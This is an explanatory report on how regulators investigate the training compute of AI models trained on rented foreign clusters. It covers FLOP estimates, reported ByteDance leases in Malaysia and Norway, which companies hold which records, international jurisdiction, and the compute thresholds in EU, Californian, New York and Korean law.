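# Investigating AI training compute used in foreign data centers: the limits of jurisdiction

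## What a compute investigator has to prove, and why a foreign cluster makes it harder

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. More compute tends to make a model more capable, so some governments use the total as a rough gauge of risk and attach legal duties to models above a set figure. The developer (the company that trains the model) counts the operations and reports the total. A compute investigation is an official check on that number. When the chips are in another country, the check raises problems of international law as well as engineering.

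A plan that the Wall Street Journal attributed to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, involves most of these difficulties. ByteDance wanted to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the chips would come in 500 GB200 NVL72 racks of 72 chips each, at a cost of around $2.5 billion. The cloud company Aolani would own and operate the chips and rent them to ByteDance. Aolani began in Singapore, has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands, and had been leasing servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025.

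The Journal attributed the plan to unnamed people familiar with the arrangements. TechNode Global noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* kept the proviso "if the plan goes through". Speaking on the record, an Aolani spokesman said the company was then running about $100 million worth of hardware, and Nvidia called such arrangements legal. None of this establishes that ByteDance has trained any particular model on such a cluster, but the reported size is specific enough to use in calculations.

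### From chips to FLOP

The basic estimate is a multiplication:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that is never idle. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from one another and whole runs stop when hardware fails. For a large run, 35% is a reasonable assumption, but the true figure may differ.

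Nvidia lists a peak of 36 × 10^15 FLOP per second for a board of eight B200s working in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. According to a footnote, this is the "sparse" rate, which applies when the chip can skip zeros arranged in a fixed pattern, and the "dense" rate is half as high. Ordinary training is dense, so the relevant peak is 18 × 10^15 for the board, or 2.25 × 10^15 per chip. At 35% of that peak, the cluster's 36,000 chips deliver about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over four days and 10^26 in about 41 days.

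The chips in the reported racks are slightly faster than the ones on that board. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives them 2.5 × 10^15 dense, and Nvidia's own total for a 72-chip rack works out to the same. Other assumptions move the answer much further:

| Peak per chip (FLOP per second) | Utilization | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 × 10^15 (B200 board, BF16) | 35% | 4.1 | 41 |
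| 2.5 × 10^15 (NVL72 rack, BF16) | 35% | 3.7 | 37 |
| 2.25 × 10^15 | 20% | 7.1 | 71 |
| 2.25 × 10^15 | 50% | 2.9 | 29 |
| 4.5 × 10^15 (B200 board, 8-bit format) | 35% | 2.0 | 20 |

An analyst who missed the footnote on sparsity would overstate the total by a factor of two. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic when the developer trained mostly in 8-bit at the same utilization would understate it by the same factor.

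A compute threshold is the total amount of training compute at which a law changes a model's legal status. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models sets it at 10^26. Legally, all that matters is whether a model reaches the threshold, so the precision an investigator needs depends on how close the run came to it. A 60-day run on all 36,000 chips would total about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP at full peak speed. It would pass 10^25 at any utilization above 2.4%, and no company would pay for a cluster that idle. It would pass 10^26 only at a utilization above about 24%. If the developer reported 20%, that would be a poor result but a possible one, and the case would then depend on a single number from the developer's own logs.

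So the investigator has to prove which chips did the work, for how long, at what utilization, and for which model.

It is often hard to establish how many chips a rented cluster contains. In a September 2026 press release, Aolani (2026) announced 22,000 more Nvidia chips for sites in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring its total to over 48,000. That implies an earlier total of about 26,000, fewer than the 36,000 in the Journal's report. The plan may have shrunk, part of the order may not have arrived, or the company may count differently, and the announcements do not settle which. A month later, Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). Such letters are even weaker evidence of installed chips than the September announcement.

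Training time is similarly hard to prove. A lease shows when a customer could use the machines, but the run may have started weeks later, stopped twice and finished early. Utilization is even harder to prove because no contract or invoice states it. The best evidence is the data the machines recorded during the run.

An investigator also has to work out how much of the cluster's computing went into a particular model. ByteDance reportedly wanted the Malaysian chips both for research and development and to meet demand from customers around the world. A chip that answers users' questions (inference) does the same kind of arithmetic as a chip in a training run, and so does one that runs a failed experiment. The cluster's total output is therefore an upper bound on what it contributed to any one model. The model's training compute could still exceed that total, because the developer may have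 done part of the training somewhere else.

### Making rules abroad and using force abroad

If the cluster were in the investigator's own country, a refusal to supply these facts could be met with a binding order, backed if necessary by a search. International law treats the order and the search as exercises of two separate powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for conduct, including some conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to carry out acts of power, such as searches, seizures and arrests, which it cannot do in another state without that state's consent.

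The classic statement of the distinction is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 *Lotus* judgment. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and the court held that international law did not forbid Turkey to apply its criminal law to the collision. But Turkey arrested him only after the steamer had docked in Constantinople. The court also stated that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it, so Turkish police could not have gone to Marseille to arrest him.

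States usually claim the power to prescribe on one of three grounds.

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. Malaysia can make rules for a data center in Johor, the state next to Singapore where much of the industry has settled, whoever owns the building and whoever rents the chips. In November 2026, after Washington blacklisted the Singapore firm Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment authority tell data-center operators not to host those companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

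A state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, on the basis of their nationality. China could require ByteDance to report a training run in Malaysia because ByteDance is a Chinese company. This basis for jurisdiction is weaker when the company works through an affiliate, a separate company under the same ultimate control, because a subsidiary incorporated in Singapore, for example, is Singaporean for most legal purposes.

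The third ground is effects, which states argue about most. A state may claim authority over conduct abroad that has consequences at home. The standard example comes from competition law. If manufacturers meet in one country and fix the price of goods they sell in another, the country whose buyers overpay can fine them. By the same reasoning, a state where a model is sold can make rules about how the developer trained it. But a model on the internet has some effect nearly everywhere, and states disagree about how direct and how large the effect has to be.

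Suppose a European regulator doubts the compute figure for a model that ByteDance trained on the Malaysian cluster and sells in Europe. The effects ground gives the EU a respectable claim to require reporting, and it can fine whatever business ByteDance has in Europe. But it cannot seize a server in Johor or force an Aolani engineer there to hand over logs. Malaysia could do both, but its officials would need a reason under Malaysian law. *Beyond the Matrix*, a 2025 CSIS survey of Southeast Asian AI governance, classed Malaysia's approach as guidelines, and the regional guide alongside it was also voluntary. On that account, Malaysia had no compute figure of its own to check.

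When a developer rents a foreign cluster, an investigator may need evidence from another company. A developer that owns its foreign cluster holds most of the evidence itself, even if it keeps that evidence abroad. In the reported plan, Aolani would hold part of the evidence, though it is not the company with the duty to report.

### What is known about training abroad

The evidence that Chinese developers train models abroad is fairly consistent, but most of it comes from anonymous sources. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers (republished in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*). The report relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said offshore training had grown steadily since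 April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Developers usually leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. DeepSeek was an exception, according to people familiar with the company, because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and trained its models in China. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

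According to that report, Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of China, so when a client wants a model adapted to its own data, that part of the training has to happen there. A developer could do most of a model's training in Malaysia and a later stage in Hangzhou. An investigator with complete records from Malaysia would then undercount the training compute by however much of the Chinese stage the relevant law counts.

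Other data does cross borders, sometimes by hand. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and had rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center. Asia Times relayed the Journal's view that the trip did not appear to break any law. CSIS describes the same drives as "smuggled", which suggests an offence that the Asia Times account does not support. The scale was modest, since if each server held eight H100-class chips, at about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the 300 servers would need about 138 days at 35% utilization to reach 10^25 FLOP. The method matters more to an investigator than the scale, because data carried across a border on hard drives leaves little trace in network traffic.

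Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, described the practice on the record to Asia Times. He said Chinese firms cannot import the chips but can send their data abroad, train a model there and bring the model back. He also sits on the board of DayOne, which runs data centers in Johor, so he knows the business but has an interest in people seeing it as normal.

By most accounts, using chips in foreign data centers remotely was normal and often lawful. US export controls governed where a chip went and put far fewer limits on who used it remotely. ByteDance was not on the main US trade blacklist, and Nvidia, which has an interest because it sells the chips, told Tom's Hardware that the rules allowed clouds outside the controlled countries "by design". The legal position is less settled than Nvidia's statement suggests. In November 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department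 agency that administers export controls on AI chips, moved to require licenses for data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also took a position on the legal status of earlier deployments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those assertions "significant but contestable".

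Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that Megaspeed supplied Chinese firms with computing power from chips in Southeast Asia. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether the company also diverted chips to China itself. The suspected illegality therefore concerns where the hardware went. Whether a developer reported its training compute correctly is a separate question, because a developer can lease chips legally and still report a false FLOP figure.

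The offshore industry was very large and nervous by late 2026. Malaysia alone had 117 data centers with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, its trade minister said in November. Aolani's Malaysian commitments for 2026 were about 80 megawatts, or 0.3% of that total, so a cluster that can pass 10^26 FLOP in six weeks could easily go unnoticed in the national figure. In the first nine months of the year, Malaysia approved data-center and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit, 35% of all approved investment. Thailand approved a TikTok infrastructure project of about $24.8 billion, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

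It is unclear how much of the planned capacity will open. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had temporarily suspended server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the US rule. A former manager of a Malaysian project, also unnamed, told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

The reaction in China is some of the better evidence of how much training had moved abroad. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) called rented overseas capacity a "crucial workaround" for developers of cutting-edge models. Its account of the three companies' budgets comes from four unnamed people, but it also reports a warning from the startup Moonshot AI that without overseas computing the gap between its major releases could stretch from six months to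 more than a year, and it quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Companies that did little of their training abroad would have less reason to object. Existing foreign clusters also remained after November, and an investigator may well be asking about a run that finished before the rule existed.

American developers have foreign sites too, and less is public about what they train there. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology giants both investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centers. In 2024, Microsoft announced $2.2 billion for Malaysia and Google committed $1 billion to Thailand. An investigator cannot tell from these investments what the data centers run. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers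 overseas* (2026) notes that inference works better close to users, while training depends much less on location, so a foreign site near a large market is weak evidence of training.

The stronger candidates are in the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers there for frontier AI, the most advanced models. In August 2026 Brookings still described them as uncertain to come about. If an American developer does train there, a US investigator can claim jurisdiction based on the developer's nationality and can easily reach the company at home. But the cluster will operate under Emirati or Saudi law, and the host government may have power to compel disclosure of data or change how the site operates.

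## Finding out where a run took place and who holds the records

One company's files rarely contain all the facts an investigator has to prove. The investigator therefore first has to identify the sites where any part of the training happened, the companies with a role at each site, and the records each company keeps. Anyone can find some of this information in public documents, and a lease in Norway shows roughly how much they reveal.

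In September 2026 Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, filed a prospectus for a stock listing in New York. It warned investors that it depended on a few large customers but did not name the biggest one. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, went through the filings. One exhibit is a $105 million loan agreement with Macquarie Bank as agent. The loan finances 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway, and the agreement refers to a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. Neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times reported that Spring was ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and had brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales.

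A bank loan reveals the type and number of chips, the site, the operator and the name on the lease. At 35% utilization, those chips would need about 64 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. But the filings don't establish that ByteDance trained a model in Glomfjord. It may have used the chips to answer users' questions. The investigator needs private records to prove the time, utilization and model involved.

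### The companies and their records

A run on rented chips can involve six companies or more. One company may fill several of the roles.

| Company | Records it normally holds | What they can prove | How they can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training logs, saved copies of the model (checkpoints), often scheduler logs | Model, utilization, time | The developer can edit them, and a run that moved between sites may leave several partial logs |
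| Affiliate that signs the lease | Lease, invoices, payments, charges passed on to the parent | Chips and period the group paid for; the link to the developer | Paid time may include idle time |
| Cloud operator | Chip-hour bills, customer-identity file, login records, power and network data, sometimes chip-utilization data and scheduler logs | Chips and time, sometimes utilization | The named customer may be an affiliate or a reseller, and the operator normally cannot see which model ran |
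| Building owner | Space lease, entry logs, delivery records, power readings by room | That hardware was present and running, and who serviced it | Several customers' machines may share a room |
| Chip seller | Orders, serial numbers, shipping papers, warranty returns | Type and number of chips, first destination | Chips can move after delivery, and the buyer may be a server maker or reseller |
| Power utility | Meter readings, connection agreement | Dates of heavy use, a ceiling on how much hardware ran | One meter may cover a whole campus, cooling included |

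Lenders may also hold records of where chips are, because a bank that finances 2,304 chips at a named site has its own reason to check that they are there.

The cloud operator's records are the best studied. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) listed what operators collect, based on the operators' privacy policies and conversations with them, and judged how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record. Customers can fake much of their identity data, including names, addresses and the IP addresses they log in from. They can distort power and network data by changing how the job runs, though this would probably slow training. It is very hard or impossible for them to alter billing data, which covers the hardware they ordered and the hours they used it.

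That makes the chip-hour bill a good place to start. A B200 at its full dense 16-bit speed performs 8.1 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes at least 1.2 million chip-hours, or about 3.5 million at 35% utilization. If a developer was billed for a total of less than 1.2 million B200 hours, it did not reach 10^25 FLOP on those chips in 16-bit arithmetic. The minimum is half that in 8-bit arithmetic. If the total is higher, the developer could have reached 10^25 FLOP, but the bills alone don't show that it did.

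The judgment about billing covers tampering by customers, but an operator writes its own bills, and one that earns most of its revenue from a single customer has a reason to alter them for that customer. The affiliate's bank statements are a useful check because a false bill would not match the payments.

Scheduler logs are more precise than bills. A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips, and its log lists the machines each job used and when the job started and ended. Who has the log depends on the lease. Some operators run the scheduler for their customers. Others provide bare machines on which the customer installs its own scheduler, so the operator can see that the machines were busy but has no list of jobs. Reading the contract first helps an investigator demand the logs from the right party. Job names are weak evidence of which model was trained, because the developer's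 engineers choose them.

Training logs come from the training program itself, which records its progress as it runs. They usually include the speed in tokens per second, a token being a word or a piece of one. With the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), that speed gives the utilization. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so:

utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip)

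Suppose the 2,304 chips in Glomfjord trained a model of 200 billion parameters at 1.5 million tokens per second. They would be doing about 1.8 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second, or 35% of their peak of 5.2 × 10^18. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, this calculation should include only the active ones. The log can be misleading even if nobody has falsified it. When hardware fails, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats some steps, and a tidied log may leave out the first attempt even though the chips did the work.

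An operator may be able to distinguish training from inference without seeing any code. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips, with fairly constant utilization, regular patterns of communication between machines and little internet traffic. In one test they describe, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly generated those jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so accuracy on a commercial cluster could be lower. Heim and colleagues also thought a 5% error rate might be too high for routine reports to a regulator. That error rate matters less to an investigator who already suspects a particular cluster and can check the result against bills and logs. The software cannot identify which of a developer's models the chips were training, so the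 investigator also needs the developer's own files.

The seller's papers are good evidence of what left the factory but weaker evidence of where it is now. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data center with links to the founder of Megaspeed. The link does not establish that Megaspeed supplied the chips. US rules bar Chinese companies from buying such chips outright, so an investigator would be unlikely to find that site among lawful delivery addresses.

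A seller may also have records of how much its customers rent out. Aolani's expansion with Nvidia includes a revenue-sharing model, and a company that takes a share of rental income normally wants accounts of that income.

Meter readings are the crudest records in the table but among the hardest for a developer to influence. A steady heavy load for nine weeks is consistent with a training run, and a load that stays near zero rules one out. If a utility will not share its readings, an outsider can estimate power use less precisely from satellite images.

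### Chips, logs and operators in different states

In the Norwegian lease, the chips are in Norway, the operator is British, the company on the contract is Singaporean and its reported parent is Chinese. The logs could be in any of these countries or elsewhere. Training logs are small files, and engineers often send them to wherever they are working. Bills are more likely to be with the operator's accounts department. Norwegian police could enter the building in Glomfjord and find 2,304 chips with no trace of a run that ended months earlier, because operators normally wipe a customer's disks before the next customer uses them.

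The location of the chips therefore determines which government can inspect hardware, entry logs and meters. The location of the logs determines who can seize the files and which data laws apply to copying them. The operator's nationality matters because a government can give a domestic company orders about records it keeps abroad, though how far such orders reach depends on the law on cloud operators. An investigator who learns only that a run took place in Norway still needs to find out where the logs are and which country the operator belongs to.

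A single head office can hold records for many sites. *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another Nscale deal, in which the Chinese company Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia. If that goes ahead, staff in London may hold billing records for Chinese customers' use of clusters on two continents. British authorities would then be well placed to obtain records of runs that had no other connection with Britain.

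The building may belong to yet another company. Xinhua reported that Aolani has letters of intent for capacity at several Malaysian sites, where it plans to supply the chips and run the operations. That suggests other companies will own the buildings. Those companies would then hold the entry logs and power readings, while Aolani would hold the bills.

### How a lease hides the user

Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that identity checks on training customers usually deal with large, identifiable companies that commit to long jobs. That is true of the company that signs, but not always of the developer behind it. Spring was easy to identify from the loan agreement, while connecting it with ByteDance took a newspaper investigation. Companies have ordinary reasons to sign through a local subsidiary, such as tax, and the FT reported that the arrangement was legal. Whatever the reason,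 an investigator who searches contracts for the developer's name will find nothing.

A developer is harder to identify when it rents from an unrelated reseller that rents from the operator, because the operator's records then contain only the reseller's name. Comparing quantities across contracts can help. If an operator rented out 2,304 chips from June to December, and a reseller supplied 2,304 chips of the same type to a customer for the same months, the two contracts probably cover the same machines.

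US export controls have given companies a reason to check who ultimately owns their customers. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies the same test to a data center's customers. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers access above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A B200 scores 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

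Any cluster that could plausibly reach 10^25 FLOP is far above that threshold. An operator with such a customer now has a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns that customer, and the file it builds for BIS would also be useful evidence in a compute investigation. The rule targets companies from countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, so it gives operators no comparable reason to investigate affiliates of American or European developers.

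### How often the operator is foreign

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often a government could claim authority over a data center abroad through the operator's nationality. They call the operator a "jurisdictional hook" because it gives the government a legal basis for authority it would otherwise lack. In mid-2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, followed up by hand where it found nothing clear, and manually checked the details they recorded. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or sold cloud services from it.

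| Operator's headquarters | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects but accounted for almost half the investment. The investment share matters more for compute investigations because a run above 10^25 FLOP needs an expensive cluster. The Chinese figures include data centers in China. Outside China, Chinese companies operated 6% of projects and accounted for 1% of value. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of all value at about 53%, a figure that seems to count Chinese companies in China as foreign.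 Without them, it would be about 49%.

The biggest gap is in the last row, which includes projects that were still plans and had no announced operator. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the value, so the 48% figure may be too low. But the sample has little on China, and more complete Chinese data would lower the American share. Value is also a rough measure of compute, because land, labor and imported hardware cost more in some countries than in others. The search question may also have favored projects with government backing, and only about a third of the projects in the sample were purely private.

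Public information is especially scarce for China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 facilities there and found that published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15. The largest tenant does not file the annual report that US-listed companies must publish, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. The Glomfjord lease is public because Nscale wanted to sell shares in New York. A private operator could have kept the same contract secret.

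The dataset also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before the growth in offshore training that the Financial Times described. ByteDance's reported arrangements with Nscale, a British operator in Norway, and Aolani, a Singaporean one in Malaysia, both belong in the row for "another foreign country". That row had almost no value in 2024, but these arrangements suggest that it has since become important. Chinese operators have also grown abroad. Alibaba Cloud opened its sixth data center in Malaysia in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

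Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They start from a Synergy Research Group estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil, then add 48% of the remaining 46%. The Synergy figure comes from a count of hyperscale (very large) data centers, while the 48% is a share of investment in projects of every size, some of them unbuilt. Because the two figures measure different things, the 76% reasonably indicates only that American reach is wide.

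Even an exact figure would measure possible legal claims, which may not get an investigator the records. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that control depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and existing agreements between states. An American operator's local contract may also be with a subsidiary of another nationality. The term "operator" covers companies that keep very different records. Richardson and colleagues' default list includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. An order to such a company might produce entry logs and power readings from a data center in Frankfurt, but probably no scheduler logs.

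### Where the map goes wrong

Investigators can easily serve a demand on the wrong company, since related companies often have similar names. The loan agreement refers to a contract with "an Nscale company", which may not be the one that is listing in New York. The first sign of a mistake is usually a prompt and truthful answer that the company has no such records. Another is a reply that contains many invoices but no logs, which suggests that the company pays for the machines but does not use them. By then the right company may have heard about the investigation, and its routine deletion of old logs may have continued for weeks. Investigators can send a request to preserve records to every company on the draft map at once, before they know which records each one holds.

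A missed second site is harder to notice because the records from the first site can be complete and accurate. The loan agreement mentions only Glomfjord, in Norway, but *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Nscale gave ByteDance access to chips in both Norway and Iceland.

The prospectus put Nscale's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $140.6 million. By Fortune's reading, 52% of that, about $73 million, came from the largest customer, which was again unnamed. If that customer was still Spring, renting only the 2,304 chips in Glomfjord, it paid about $7.30 per chip per hour over those six months. An investigator with the lease could compare that figure with the contract price. If the contract price was much lower, either Spring was also renting other chips, in Norway or elsewhere, or the largest customer was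 someone else.

The developer's files can also hint that a run used a second cluster. A training log may begin at step 40,000 instead of zero, the billed chip-hours may be too few for the compute the developer reported, or there may be large transfers of checkpoint files to an unfamiliar address. Operators may soon have relevant documents too, because the BIS threshold adds together "linked" data centers that share resources and balance work as one unit. Lawyers at a company like Aolani, which plans to run chips in both Malaysia and the Philippines, will want to know whether its sites count as linked, and their answer would help show whether one run could have used both.

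The opposite mistake is to count the same work twice, for example by adding a reseller's bills to the operator's. The loan agreement for Glomfjord lists 2,304 chips, which can supply at most 55,296 chip-hours a day. A higher daily total means that two bills cover the same machines or that the site has more chips than the agreement lists.

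## Which AI laws reach a training run carried out abroad

An investigator who has traced a run to Glomfjord or Johor still needs a law that applies to it. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act all attach duties to models above a compute threshold, and none of them exempts a model because it was trained on chips abroad. A foreign run usually comes under these laws because of something the developer does afterwards, such as selling the model in the law's territory.

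| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | 10^26, plus tests of technology and impact |
| Link to a foreign run | Placing the model on the EU market; most non-EU developers need an EU representative | No territorial clause | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Effect on the Korean market or users; larger foreign companies need a Korean agent |
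| Investigator | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office receives filings | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| What it may demand | Information needed to assess the developer's compliance; access to the model | What general subpoena powers allow | Required filings; otherwise what general subpoena powers allow | Materials relevant to a suspected breach |
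| Entry to premises | Not for duties on models | No power in the law | No power in the law | Yes, the company's premises in Korea |

### The laws set at 10^26

The 10^26 FLOP threshold alone rules out many cases. The 2,304 chips at Glomfjord would need about 640 days at 35% utilization to pass it. If ByteDance trained a model only there, the EU law is the only one of the four likely to cover it.

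California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts both integer and floating-point operations toward its compute threshold, including those used in later fine-tuning. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above that threshold. Developers whose corporate group has annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law has no territorial clause, so whether it applies to a foreign developer depends on general American rules, mainly on whether the company does enough business in California for the state's courts to hear the case.

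SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute. A large developer above the threshold must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, but one that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, has to do neither. A Californian investigator may therefore have no filings from the company and no compute figure to check. Only the Attorney General can sue under the law, and would need general investigative powers to get the training logs.

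New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to the Californian law, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It does have a territorial clause, so it covers a model trained in Malaysia once the developer deploys that model in New York. Large developers must also file a statement about their identity and ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which could help an investigator connect a leasing affiliate with its parent.

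South Korea's act, in force since January 22, 2026, explicitly relies on the effects ground. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The 10^26 figure is in the government's implementing decree, which adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widespread its risks would be. A foreign company with no Korean address must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any of several size tests, such as averaging a million Korean users a day.

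Article 40 of the Korean act lets the ministry demand materials when it suspects a breach and send officials into the company's offices to examine its books and documents. No other law in the table gives investigators an express right of entry in a compute case. The right is of little use for investigating a training run abroad, though, because a foreign developer's office in Seoul, if it has one, is more likely to handle sales than to keep scheduler logs.

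### What a developer has to write down for Europe

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, if the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes all compute meant to improve the model before release, including the first training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A stage carried out in Malaysia and a later one in Hangzhou both count toward the total.

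A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including its capabilities and number of users. An investigator who can prove only 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore not need to prove that the training run reached the threshold.

The duty to document compute starts at a much lower level of compute. It applies to every "general-purpose" model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as an indicator for models that generate language, images or video. The Glomfjord cluster would pass that in about 15 hours. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", must draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of the relevant annex,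 lists what the documentation must cover, including the computational resources used in training, the training time, "other relevant details", and known or estimated energy use. It doesn't list the location of the chips, which might count as a relevant detail, but a developer could reasonably leave it out.

The AI Office can check these entries against one another from Brussels. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 200 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that corresponds to 7.5 trillion tokens. Annex XI also requires developers to report the amount of training data. If the developer reports 15 trillion tokens, the compute should be nearer 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer used only half the data.

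Energy use gives a rougher check. At 35% utilization, B200 chips need about 3.2 million chip-hours for 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the run uses about 6.3 gigawatt-hours. A developer that entered 20 gigawatt-hours either did about three times the computation it reported or used its hardware inefficiently. These checks catch mistakes and careless lies, but a developer that falsifies one entry can adjust the others to match.

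The exemption for open-source models is circular. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that estimates its open model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no duty to document the calculation behind its exemption, though the Commission can still ask about the figure.

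Developers may also have longer to comply for older models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, but developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025. A developer that finished a training run in spring 2025 may therefore not yet owe any documentation for the resulting model.

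### Who has to answer the Commission

Article 91 is the Commission's main tool in a compute case. The Commission may request the required documentation or any additional information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. That wording is broad enough to cover scheduler logs, leases, invoices and the developer's own FLOP calculation. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The article does not limit requests to records stored in the EU, though courts in other fields have had to decide how far a company must go to fetch records from abroad.

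Article 91 of the AI Act requires only the developer to answer the Commission's questions, which is its main weakness when a model is trained on a rented cluster. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, also lets the Commission question other businesses likely to know about a suspected infringement, but the AI Act gives it no such power over general-purpose models. If ByteDance gives an inadequate answer, the Commission cannot use Article 91 to ask Aolani or Nscale for the chip-hour bill.

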